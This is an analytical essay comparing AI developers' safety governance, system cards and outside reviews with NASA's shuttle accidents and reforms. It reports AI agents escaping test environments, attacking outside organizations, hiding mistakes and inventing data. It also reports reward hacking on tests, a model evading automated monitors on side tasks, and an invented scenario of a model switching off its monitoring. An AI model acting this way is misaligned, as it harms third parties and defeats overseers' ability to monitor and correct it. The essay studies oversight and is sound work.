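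The later changes look more like learning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing overhead, so the stricter approach changed practice as well as wording. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced them as a process and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. The post says only that the company's top advisers "may" review these decisions, so they do not necessarily see each one.

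Five hand-picked changes can't settle the question, and the test is also flawed because a company can loosen a rule in response to competitors and still be right. If a pause by one developer would leave the total danger unchanged, dropping a promise to pause is a correction. Anthropic also announced its change and defended it in public, whereas the shuttle managers relaxed their standard one flight at a time and never asked whether to abandon the designers' rule against any erosion.

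The other weakness is that written policy and actual decisions can differ. Marshall had a formal constraint against launching, but Lawrence Mulloy waived it six times. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause, but it still delayed a training run nine months later. A study that coded only written policies would rate Marshall as more cautious than Anthropic.

### Warnings before the July breach

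The Hugging Face breach would closely resemble the loss of Challenger if managers had examined and accepted smaller anomalies beforehand.

At least one sign of trouble was on record. On June 26 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate of how long a software task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, in which the model got a passing result without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, so people at the company had read it. The same training method can lead a model to cheat on a programming test or to attack another company, though these are very different acts. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models trained by reward get better at gaming those rewards as they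 become more capable, which can include getting around safety barriers.

OpenAI's executives had also received a more direct warning. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Reporters saw the messages, so the exchange does not depend only on memory. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

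If the account is accurate, this is the clearest example of go-fever in the public record on AI. Executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason in writing, whereas investigators of the shuttle accidents had to infer the schedule's influence from slides, screensavers and testimony. NASA's decisions looked responsible at the time because its staff had analyzed the problem and explained why it was acceptable. The executives appear to have skipped that step, so this is a case of schedule pressure more than of normalization of deviance.

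Many of the other incidents don't fit normalization either, because nobody at the companies had noticed them, and managers can't get used to a danger they have never seen. The New York Times counts about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions, including by hacking or trying to breach organizations, hiding mistakes, inventing data or moving files onto the open internet. It adds that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic had also escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without those companies' knowledge. After a new escape in September, OpenAI searched its records and found earlier, undetected cases of unauthorized internet access. These cases are more like the two foam losses from the bipod ramp that NASA discovered only in 2003. Companies need better monitoring to detect such incidents before anyone can judge whether managers respond well to them.

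The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By late October, the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

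So the answer for the months before July is only partly known. People had recorded a tendency to cheat and a lack of monitoring, and the second warning apparently changed nothing. It is unclear whether managers had also seen smaller escapes and tolerated them, since the newspaper's account contains no example.

### Pauses and a shelved model

After July, OpenAI behaved much less like NASA. It paused in August, then stopped training its most capable models again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access despite the new protections. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 with the training systems cut off from the live internet.

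Vaughan's cycle also includes a warning, a repair and a return to flight, so a repair alone doesn't show that a company has broken the cycle. Whether the standard loosens or tightens matters more. Each time O-rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol accepted a little more damage. OpenAI responded to a second escape by removing internet access from frontier training, which reduced the opportunity for another. But it paused training only briefly, resuming within two weeks of the announcement, and it judged for itself that the repairs were good enough.

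OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The New York Times, its researchers had raised security concerns about the model. This is the strongest piece of evidence against the comparison with Challenger, because technical staff objected to a launch and managers, unlike those at Thiokol, held the model back.

Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after incidents of its own. It went further in November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,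 said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The same day, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These decisions gave up valuable time. Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Executives who cared only about the schedule would not give that up, whereas NASA's managers did not suspend shuttle flights to redesign the booster joint until after Challenger was lost.

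Still, NASA also stopped for some problems, grounding the whole fleet in 2002 over visible cracks while foam continued to fall. OpenAI's two training pauses followed an attack on another company and an escape through new defenses, both of which were hard to ignore. The pauses show that the company will stop for a confirmed breach, but they show less about how it treats an ambiguous worry when a deadline is near. OpenAI's decision to hold back on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay are better evidence of that, because neither model had caused a known disaster at the time.

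Holding back a release also removes only part of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Researchers who knew the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. That fear was about a future decision, so it could be justified even though both companies had recently stopped. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

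### Would a safe company show the same signs?

Investigators studied Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because they ended badly. Many organizations have tight schedules, optimistic managers and specialists who feel ignored, but most never have a catastrophe. NASA approved the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last with much the same procedures. OpenAI launched GPT-4o after a week of tests, and no known catastrophe followed.

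Barkett and colleagues partly accept this objection. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure." We need that frequency to judge risk. Suppose 1 percent of organizations doing dangerous work will have a disaster, and 90 percent of those show the four mechanisms beforehand. An organization's chance of disaster, if it shows the mechanisms, then depends on how common they are among organizations that stay safe.

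| Share of safe organizations that show the mechanisms | Chance of disaster for an organization that shows them |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 percent |

The calculation for the first row is 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083. In the last row the signs provide no information, because safe and unsafe organizations show them equally often. Case studies of disasters can help estimate only the assumed 90 percent, not the values in the left-hand column.

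Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation, health care and rail. They take this as a sign that the dynamics are part of how organizations manage risk when they compete. Because the dynamics are so widespread, finding them at a company doesn't help predict whether it is heading for a disaster.

The objection is weaker when applied to particular decisions. An executive who answers a warning about monitoring by citing the release date has reasoned badly, no matter how often companies do this without a disaster, because the date is not evidence about whether monitoring works. The shuttle cases are more useful for recognizing such mistakes than for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is.

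Hindsight also makes the warnings hard to judge. Once people know that agents attacked Hugging Face, an email about poor monitoring seems to have predicted the attack. Executives at a large AI company presumably receive many warnings, and reporters looking for the origins of a breach will find the ones that came true. Without seeing the others, nobody can say how much this one should have stood out. Hindsight also makes METR's remarks about cheating seem more telling, though few readers in June would have taken them as a sign of an attack on another company.

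Documents written before the event remove part of the hindsight problem because they show that somebody raised the issue and what answer came back. They can't show how alarming the message seemed among all the others that week. The employees' emails are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's executives had been told and weaker evidence that they should have foreseen a breach. But the employees were asking for more monitoring of the tests, which would have cost far less than canceling a release. A modest chance that the employees were right would have justified it, as with the pictures of Columbia's wing.

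Researchers can avoid both objections by recording decisions before anyone knows the outcome, including those that later turn out well. Barkett and colleagues propose doing this with successive versions of the companies' safety policies, matched against the dates of incidents and rivals' releases. Studying the decisions themselves would be better where companies disclose them. Anthropic's training run, now due to start in January 2027, would be a good place to begin, because the company has already said what it wants to fix first.

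## What could a summary hide from the people who approve an AI system?

NASA's senior managers relied on other people's summaries, so they missed dissent, trends, waivers and the limits of tests. Headline findings in AI safety reports from 2026 have also left out dissent, trends and the limits of tests, although the companies had often published these details elsewhere. A parallel to NASA's hidden waivers is harder to find.

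Outsiders can't see most of what AI executives read. For Claude Opus 4.6, three teams at Anthropic tested the model and summarized their findings in a report. A fourth team criticized the report, and both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Thiokol's engineers had no such way to get their objections to top officials. The public got Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long account of the tests, but the executives may have seen information that the card leaves out.

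### Sixteen people and one sentence

Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, but its automated tests could no longer settle the question. The model scored 0.6124 on one set of small research projects, and only a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule the ability out. In another test, with experimental software around it, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve even a 300-fold speedup.

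The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The result looks weaker the more closely one examines the answers. The last row of this table comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined a later report that relied on the same survey.

| Where the result appears | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| The card's opening conclusions | None of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job, even with the tools expected soon |
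| The same card, 172 pages later | 11 thought a replacement unlikely within three months, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible; Anthropic then contacted those five |
| METR's review | One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and "unlikely" covered any chance below 50 percent |

The opening conclusions did mention that some respondents thought the model could already meet the threshold with powerful enough tools. Anthropic also had a good reason to contact the five, because several had contradicted themselves. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to the card, all five either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

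Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers pointed to danger. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made their answers too reassuring, nobody would have found out. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Before Challenger's launch, Marshall's director had likewise heard that everyone now agreed.

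The survey's wording caused further problems. If all 16 people had put the chance of a replacement at 45 percent, they would all have ticked "unlikely" and the headline would have been the same. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people toward that answer. After its experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work. The staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by anywhere from 30 to 700 percent.

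The survey also asked only about full automation. METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction, so even a unanimous and well-founded "no" would have left that risk unexamined.

### What outside reviewers found

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged the evidence "inadequate to establish this". With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science.

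That second reason resembles NASA's appeal to its safe flights, but it is better evidence here. If a model could automate a field of research, people would probably notice in ordinary use, whereas a weak O-ring could go unnoticed until a cold morning. But METR published its review in May, and the executives who approved the model in February had no such record to consult.

METR had more information in November, when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it read a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An executive who read only "the risk is low" would have learned a conclusion METR accepts, but not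 that the models may have crossed that threshold.

Outside reviewers can also identify trends that a report on a single model would not show. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain was due to AI itself. METR's staff said they disagreed about some of this.

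The public still had to take much of the November work on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

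Two other reviews in October had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary.

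| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research at Anthropic, May | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Sensitive details or the entire review; it withheld nothing |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October | The internal report only | Any part or the entire review; it withheld nothing |
| Monitoring at OpenAI, October | Internal code, documents and some staff | Sensitive details, and the reviewers could not disclose what it removed |
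| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Non-public information; it withheld most of the best evidence |

In these four cases, the reviewers with the most access could publish the least of what they had seen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, but that evaluators can see it and publish reasoned conclusions. That is better than having only the company's word, but the public still receives another summary. It must trust METR much as NASA's headquarters trusted Marshall, although METR, unlike Marshall, was not responsible for the system it reviewed.

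### Test limits, trends and moved lines

A biology trial in the Opus 4.6 card shows how a summary can omit a limitation. Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help. In its opening conclusions, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than the older Opus 4.5, and used this to judge that the new model had not crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. It mentioned only in the detailed section that the groups had different amounts of time.

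| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures per protocol, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Failures fell with each extra day, so the apparent step backward from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be due to the deadline rather than the model. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility, but not in the conclusions. The omission probably did not change the decision, because all three averages were well above the level that Anthropic considered alarming.

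Anthropic had also changed that level. In earlier rounds, it treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After more analysis and expert advice, it lowered the level to 1.8, which it thought better reflected how hard it is to turn a written protocol into a real virus. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both levels, but the change raised its margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8 without any change in the model. Lawrence Mulloy's margins on the O-rings had also depended on the limit he measured from. Anthropic disclosed both the old level and its reason for the new one, so a reader can judge the change.

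*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a newer model, argued that Anthropic might have given the model too little computing power on a difficult biology task to show its full ability. It recommended giving the model more, or providing evidence of how the score changes as computing power increases. A low score from a model that ran out of computing power is weak evidence of what a well-funded user could do with it.

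Anthropic wrote that one of its biology tests could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. Scores on that test had risen from 0.488 to 0.524 to 0.603 over three models, and Anthropic declined to treat the test as strong evidence of safety. In its later card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities did not exceed those of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low. The comparison is reasonable if the company assessed Mythos Preview well, but a reader has to find that assessment to learn what standard Opus 4.8 was held to. NASA's reviewers similarly compared new damage with the damage they had accepted last time.

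A report can also be accurate about a model that is no longer the most capable one in use. METR noted that Anthropic's February Risk Report made no claims about Mythos Preview. On a forum, joanv pointed out (*joanv's Shortform*) that Anthropic had given its staff an early version of that model on February 24, apparently the day the report came out, and asked whether the report should have mentioned it. Someone who remembered only "very low risk" could easily have applied it to the wrong model.

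None of these cases matches Mulloy's waivers. The closest is the research test on which Opus 4.6 scored above the 0.6 threshold, because Opus 4.5 had already passed it with 0.604. Passing meant only that the test could no longer rule the ability out, and Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had exceeded most such thresholds. It planned to drop tests like this one because they were no longer informative. That is sensible, but unless someone keeps the old results together, later readers won't see that successive models passed the threshold and were released.

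### When the model helps to test itself

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own tests, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurements. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because it believed its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations.

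*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum essay, compares this with the O-rings and calls it normalization of deviance. The essay claims that Anthropic applied no formal protocol and that nobody independently verified the affected software. The passage in the card doesn't mention either, so the essay treats missing information as fact. It also leaves out Anthropic's reasons and the planned mitigations. The comparison is further weakened because the O-rings came back scorched, whereas there is no sign that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything.

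Another forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. The forum's filter rejected the post as AI-written, and its author said that four AI models had helped to draft and check it, but its argument is half right. Anthropic cited a lack of evidence against Opus 4.6, which is only as reliable as the tests, and the model had helped to repair some of them. Anthropic's other reason, its confidence in its training methods, doesn't depend on those particular tests.

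AI assistance changes how evidence reaches executives in three ways, some better supported than others. It clearly increases the volume of evidence. The card is 212 pages long, and automated audits for it covered thousands of transcripts. Nobody approving a release could read that much, so the decision depends more on the people or AI systems that summarize it.

AI summaries can also improve the evidence. Anthropic tried a Claude-based comparison of its research tests, which found grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of a coding test. Staff had found the same behavior in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts. Automated checks also miss problems. After release, a better detector found 11 more answers that Opus 4.6 agents had reached by unintended means in a web-search test. Correcting them lowered the score only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

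The second change is that the tester and the tested can share weaknesses. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a secondary summary by hugobowne, lists Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer in the testing of its successor, Mythos Preview. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of the faults get past both, but if the second reviewer misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, 6 percent do. We can only guess whether related Claude models overlap that much. Anthropic has shown, more narrowly, that when told to finish suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, Opus 4.6 did so better than earlier models. It could also often tell a test from real use without saying so, according to a system card passage quoted in a LessWrong post, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*.

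The third and most speculative change is that if an AI agent writes the test, repairs the code and summarizes the result, there may be no engineer who knows enough to object. During Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha could warn that managers had the wrong impression because he knew the analysis himself. Anthropic warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand, but it did not report that this had happened with Opus 4.6. METR could correct the survey headline because people at Anthropic still knew what each respondent had said and told METR about the missing answer.

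### An invented approval summary

The two summaries below are invented, and no company wrote them. They describe the same test of an imaginary model. This is the short one:

> The model had 20 opportunities to switch off its monitoring software and took none of them. We assess the risk as low and recommend release.

The longer one restores what the first left out:

> The model had 20 opportunities to switch off its monitoring software and took none of them. A model that switches it off 1 time in 100 would still pass this test about four times in five. Every run lasted less than an hour, but customers will leave the model working for days. Failed attempts to change the monitor's settings rose from none to one to four over our last three models. Two of our five testers oppose release until we have done week-long runs, which would take nine days. We released the last two models without week-long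 runs.

The test result is the same in both versions. The "four times in five" comes from 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, the chance of 20 clean runs if the true rate is 1 percent. By the method used earlier for the shuttle's safe flights, 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. Even at 1 percent, a model with 10,000 such opportunities a day would switch off its monitoring about 100 times a day.

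An executive who reads the longer version might still approve the release, but they would know that two testers disagree, that settling the disagreement would take nine days, and that the company has now skipped the same test twice. An executive who reads only the short version would have no reason to ask about any of this.

The longer version takes less than a minute to read, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving those details out. Choosing what to include is harder for a real model, which has hundreds of test results, each with its own caveats. A manager who received all of them would have as much trouble picking out the important ones as NASA's managers did. The summary should keep the caveats that could change the decision, which in this example are the missing long runs and the testers' objection. The people who ran the test are best placed to choose these caveats, which is another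 reason to worry if those people are no longer there.

### The reply that system cards are public

AI companies publish far more than NASA did before Challenger. Thiokol's memos expressing concern became public only after the accident, whereas anyone could read the details of Anthropic's survey in its system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi sharply criticized the company's reliance on that survey but called its disclosures "miles better" than its competitors'. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic because companies that disclose less give outsiders less to criticize. The imbalance doesn't show that Anthropic's summaries are worse.

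Public criticism exposed the survey's weakness, and METR's review led Anthropic to correct its account. But outsiders normally see a system card only after the company has decided to release the model, so they can influence the next decision, and perhaps a withdrawal, but not the approval. thezvi quotes the researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" while crediting Anthropic for its openness.

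## Which of NASA's reforms worked, and which could AI companies use?

After each accident, NASA tried to give people outside the shuttle program more say over whether to fly. The first attempt had mostly failed by 2003. The second has lasted longer, and objections now reach the decision-makers, who can still overrule them. NASA has been most willing to take risks seriously when it had another way to keep the crew safe.

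### A safety office without authority

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster and flew the shuttle again in September 1988. It also moved management of the program from Johnson to headquarters, so that warnings would be less likely to go no further than one center. Nobody had invited safety staff to the teleconference before Challenger's launch, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that most safety groups at Kennedy reported to the supervisors in charge of preparing the shuttle. The commission recommended a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA.

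According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each center's own safety organization still reported to the center's director. The shuttle program then lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA cut the workforce and handed some duties, including safety oversight, to contractors. In September 2001 a senior official, William Readdy, testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

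The board concluded that three old problems had returned by the time Columbia was lost: too little concern about unexpected behavior, safety staff who stayed silent, and schedule pressure. It blamed NASA's culture, which had survived the reorganization. Another, simpler explanation for the safety staff's silence is that they still worked for the directors of the centers they were supposed to check.

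After Columbia, NASA separated technical judgment from program management more firmly. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, explained the arrangement in SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*. The chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief medical officer now serve as "technical authorities" who give independent advice, so a decision no longer depends on the program manager alone. Each has staff inside the project teams. NASA also set up the Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists investigate problems independently of the programs, and a formal way for people who disagree to appeal to higher managers.

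### Two no-go votes on a launch certificate

NASA tested these reforms in June 2006, when it had to decide whether to launch Discovery on STS-121. A large piece of foam had come off the tank on the previous flight, the first since Columbia, and NASA had removed the ramp it came from. The biggest remaining worry was the ice-frost ramps, the foam that covered a set of brackets. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reported that a new design had done worse than the old one in the wind tunnel. Managers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning that without a redesign, their foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point during the program. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

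Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, both voted no-go. On the launch certificate, both men crossed out the printed line saying that they concurred with the mission and wrote their own words. Scolese's began, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle." Neither appealed, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station until a second shuttle came for them. In their joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but that they believed the crew could return safely.

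Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. He gave his reasons at a press conference, recorded in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He did not believe that a loss was probable, because the shuttle had flown 114 times without losing a vehicle to the ice-frost ramps. By the method used for Challenger, that record is compatible with a risk of up to 2.6 percent each time. Griffin was thinking about the next 16 flights, and over that many the risk could reach

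1 − (1 − 0.026)^16 ≈ 0.34

The one-in-three chance of disaster is an upper limit, but a record that can't rule out odds that high can't show that disaster is improbable. Griffin partly conceded this. NASA's models predicted a worse problem than the flights had shown, and he called the mismatch a red flag that NASA did not understand the foam well enough.

His argument about rescue was stronger. He said he would have had to think harder about putting a crew aboard without the station as a shelter. If *d* is the chance of severe damage during launch and *s* is the chance that inspection and rescue would save the crew, the risk to the crew from foam is *d* × (1 − *s*). With *d* at 2.6 percent and *s* at 90 percent, that risk is 0.26 percent. With *s* at 50 percent, it is 1.3 percent. NASA had never rescued a shuttle crew, so any value for *s* was a guess. O'Connor made a similar point in *STS-121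 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*, where he described the strain of keeping nine people on the station and added, "It's not like you've brought them home yet."

Griffin also openly cited the schedule. NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and he did not want to delay station flights until they piled up in the final year. He accepted what he called a programmatic risk, meaning that he would not want to continue the shuttle program after another major accident. William Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, added that NASA almost needed to fly to learn how the foam failed. The failed redesign gave him some grounds for this view, but flying to learn meant using a crewed flight as an experiment.

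The reforms had changed who knew about the danger. The top two levels of management heard nothing about Thiokol's objections in 1986, but in 2006 the objections were on the certificate, and reporters asked the administrator about them the same day. Wayne Hale, who had looked into getting pictures of Columbia's wing in 2003, was now the shuttle program manager. Lawrence Mulloy had kept his launch constraint within Marshall, whereas Hale put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he thought the risk was too great for a program manager to accept alone.

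Hale also said that before Columbia, some people would have kept quiet in the review and complained in the hallway afterward. NASA's managers had an interest in saying that the culture had improved, but the handwritten notes support their claim. But Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia board, said he didn't know whether NASA had changed its culture when asked in Aerospace America's *Steven Wallace, Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, roughly 20 years after the accident.

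The technical authorities had no veto. Griffin said they were obliged to tell him exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice." If NASA flew only when everyone agreed, he argued, it would not need an administrator. Somebody does have to decide when specialists disagree, but Griffin was also responsible for finishing the station by 2010. Discovery launched in July and returned safely, but that doesn't show the decision to launch was sound, just as Challenger's earlier flights didn't show that the shuttle was safe.

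### A valve and a heat shield

NASA handled a different warning more cautiously in 2009. A piece of a hydrogen valve had broken off during the launch of Endeavour the previous November, though Endeavour landed safely. NASA planned to launch Discovery on STS-119 in February, but managers ended a long readiness review without clearing it to fly. Discovery launched on March 15, after engineers had tested how much damage a loose fragment could do and inspected the valves for cracks.

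After foam came off STS-112 in October 2002, managers let the next shuttle fly without first requiring an explanation of the cause. In 2009, after a valve broke on a shuttle that returned safely, they made the next one wait. The valve was an easier case because engineers had the broken part to examine, and the delay was only about a month. Still, the old anomaly rules had been meant to make managers wait like this.

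The heat shield for Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the Moon since Apollo, was a harder case. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, charred material broke away from the Orion capsule's heat shield in a way engineers had not predicted. NASA announced in December 2024 that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. Technicians had already installed the same type of shield on the Artemis II capsule, and NASA decided to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, publicly disputed that NASA understood the problem well enough.

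NASA had done more to explain this damage than it had ever done for the foam, and had reproduced the cracking on the ground. But the argument that persuaded O'Connor and Scolese not to appeal in 2006 didn't apply, because a crew coming back from the Moon can't shelter in a space station. That makes *s* close to zero, so almost all the safety has to come from a low *d*. NASA therefore needed better evidence about the shield than Griffin had needed about the foam.

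### The Starliner decision and what came before it

Boeing's Starliner capsule took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024, on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time the astronauts could not fully control it. They and the ground controllers recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether to send the astronauts home in the same capsule.

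On August 24, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) reported that every organization polled had agreed, including the three technical authorities and the Engineering and Safety Center. Ground tests had shown that a Teflon valve part could swell and restrict propellant flow, but NASA was not confident it could predict how the thrusters would behave. NASA (2024) explained that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for flying people, whereas it had launched Challenger despite inconclusive data.

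Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent, this time in the crew module. If the one remaining backup had also failed, any crew aboard would have died. The capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, but NASA was right not to count on it.

NASA's investigation of the flight, published in February 2026, was much less flattering. Investigators interviewed 66 people, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some felt NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others thought forceful managers at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for Starliner, and one person compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill." SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) adds that responsibility for decisions was unclear and that NASA staff outside the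 commercial crew program, which managed Starliner, felt shut out.

The independent advisers therefore did not prevent the old burden-of-proof problem, though NASA eventually made the cautious decision. That decision was easier because NASA had also hired SpaceX to fly astronauts, so Wilmore and Williams could wait for seats on its Crew Dragon. They spent more than eight months on the station and took two of the four seats on the next Dragon flight, but the program could continue.

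The reforms did less to stop NASA from launching the crew. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigators of those flights had often stopped before finding the cause and had sometimes accepted the failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA agreed to fly people before settling whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. This closely follows the cycle Diane Vaughan described for the O-rings.

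The investigators thought NASA's hands-off contract was partly responsible. Under it, Boeing designed and built Starliner and sold NASA the flights as a service. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), Isaacman wrote that NASA didn't fully understand how far Boeing's design compromises went. In SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), he said NASA had lacked the knowledge to certify the craft with confidence. Independent engineers need this kind of information to object to a design's weaknesses.

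The schedule also wore people down. For 41 months of a five-year period, the program was within six months of a planned launch. NASA also acknowledged that wanting two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced its engineering decisions. Having a second company made it possible for NASA to reject Starliner, but managers were reluctant to do so because they wanted to keep both.

### What an AI company would need

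An AI company would get limited benefit from NASA's reforms if it copied only the job titles. The table shows what each reform depended on.

| NASA's reform | What limited it | What an AI company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authorities outside the program | The administrator could overrule them | A safety chief with a protected budget, who reports to the board and can stop a release |
| Engineering and Safety Center | NASA knew too little about Boeing's design | Testers with their own computing time and direct access to the model, the training records and the incident logs |
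| Formal dissent and appeal | Some people on Starliner still felt that managers dismissed dissent | A rule that objections reach the person who decides in the objector's own words |

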